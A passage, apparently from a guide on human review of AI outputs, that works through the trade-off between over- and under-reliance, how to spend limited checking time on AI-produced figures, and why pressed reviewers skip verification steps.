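*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Searching for contrary facts can reduce over-reliance, but it can also increase under-reliance, because reviewers will sometimes find facts that seem to contradict a correct answer.

Suppose the model is right about 190 of 200 figures. As in the earlier example, the search finds a contradiction for 60% of the wrong figures and 10% of the right ones, so it flags 6 wrong figures and 19 right ones. Rejecting all 25 would catch 6 errors but also discard 19 correct figures. Checking the 25 again would usually be better, and would take about two hours at five minutes each. If there is no time for that, rejecting them all still makes sense when a wrong figure does much more harm than a missing one, as with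 drug doses.

### When time runs short

Even a 10-second pause adds 50 minutes when repeated on 300 outputs. In the cholera example, suppose a free check takes one minute and the full procedure takes eight. In two hours, a reviewer could check 120 figures freely or 15 with the full procedure. If 12 of the 120 are wrong and free checks catch 40% of errors, the reviewer would find about five. Even if the full procedure catches 80%, using it on 15 figures chosen at random would find only about one error, because most of the wrong figures would go unchecked.

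The full procedure would do as well as the free checks only if those 15 figures included six of the 12 errors. A team with little time should therefore save it for figures that are especially likely to be wrong, such as those on which two models disagree, or that would do the most harm if wrong, such as those that determine where supplies go.

People under pressure may also skip steps. Lenz and colleagues suggest that brief but demanding instructions could backfire by adding to people's mental load, although they did not test this. Most of the analysts trained in ACH ignored its central rule during a scheduled training day, and more would probably do so under a real deadline. Software that hides the AI's figure until the reviewer has entered their own is harder to skip than an instruction to read the source first, but it can't stop a hurried reviewer from entering the first number they see.
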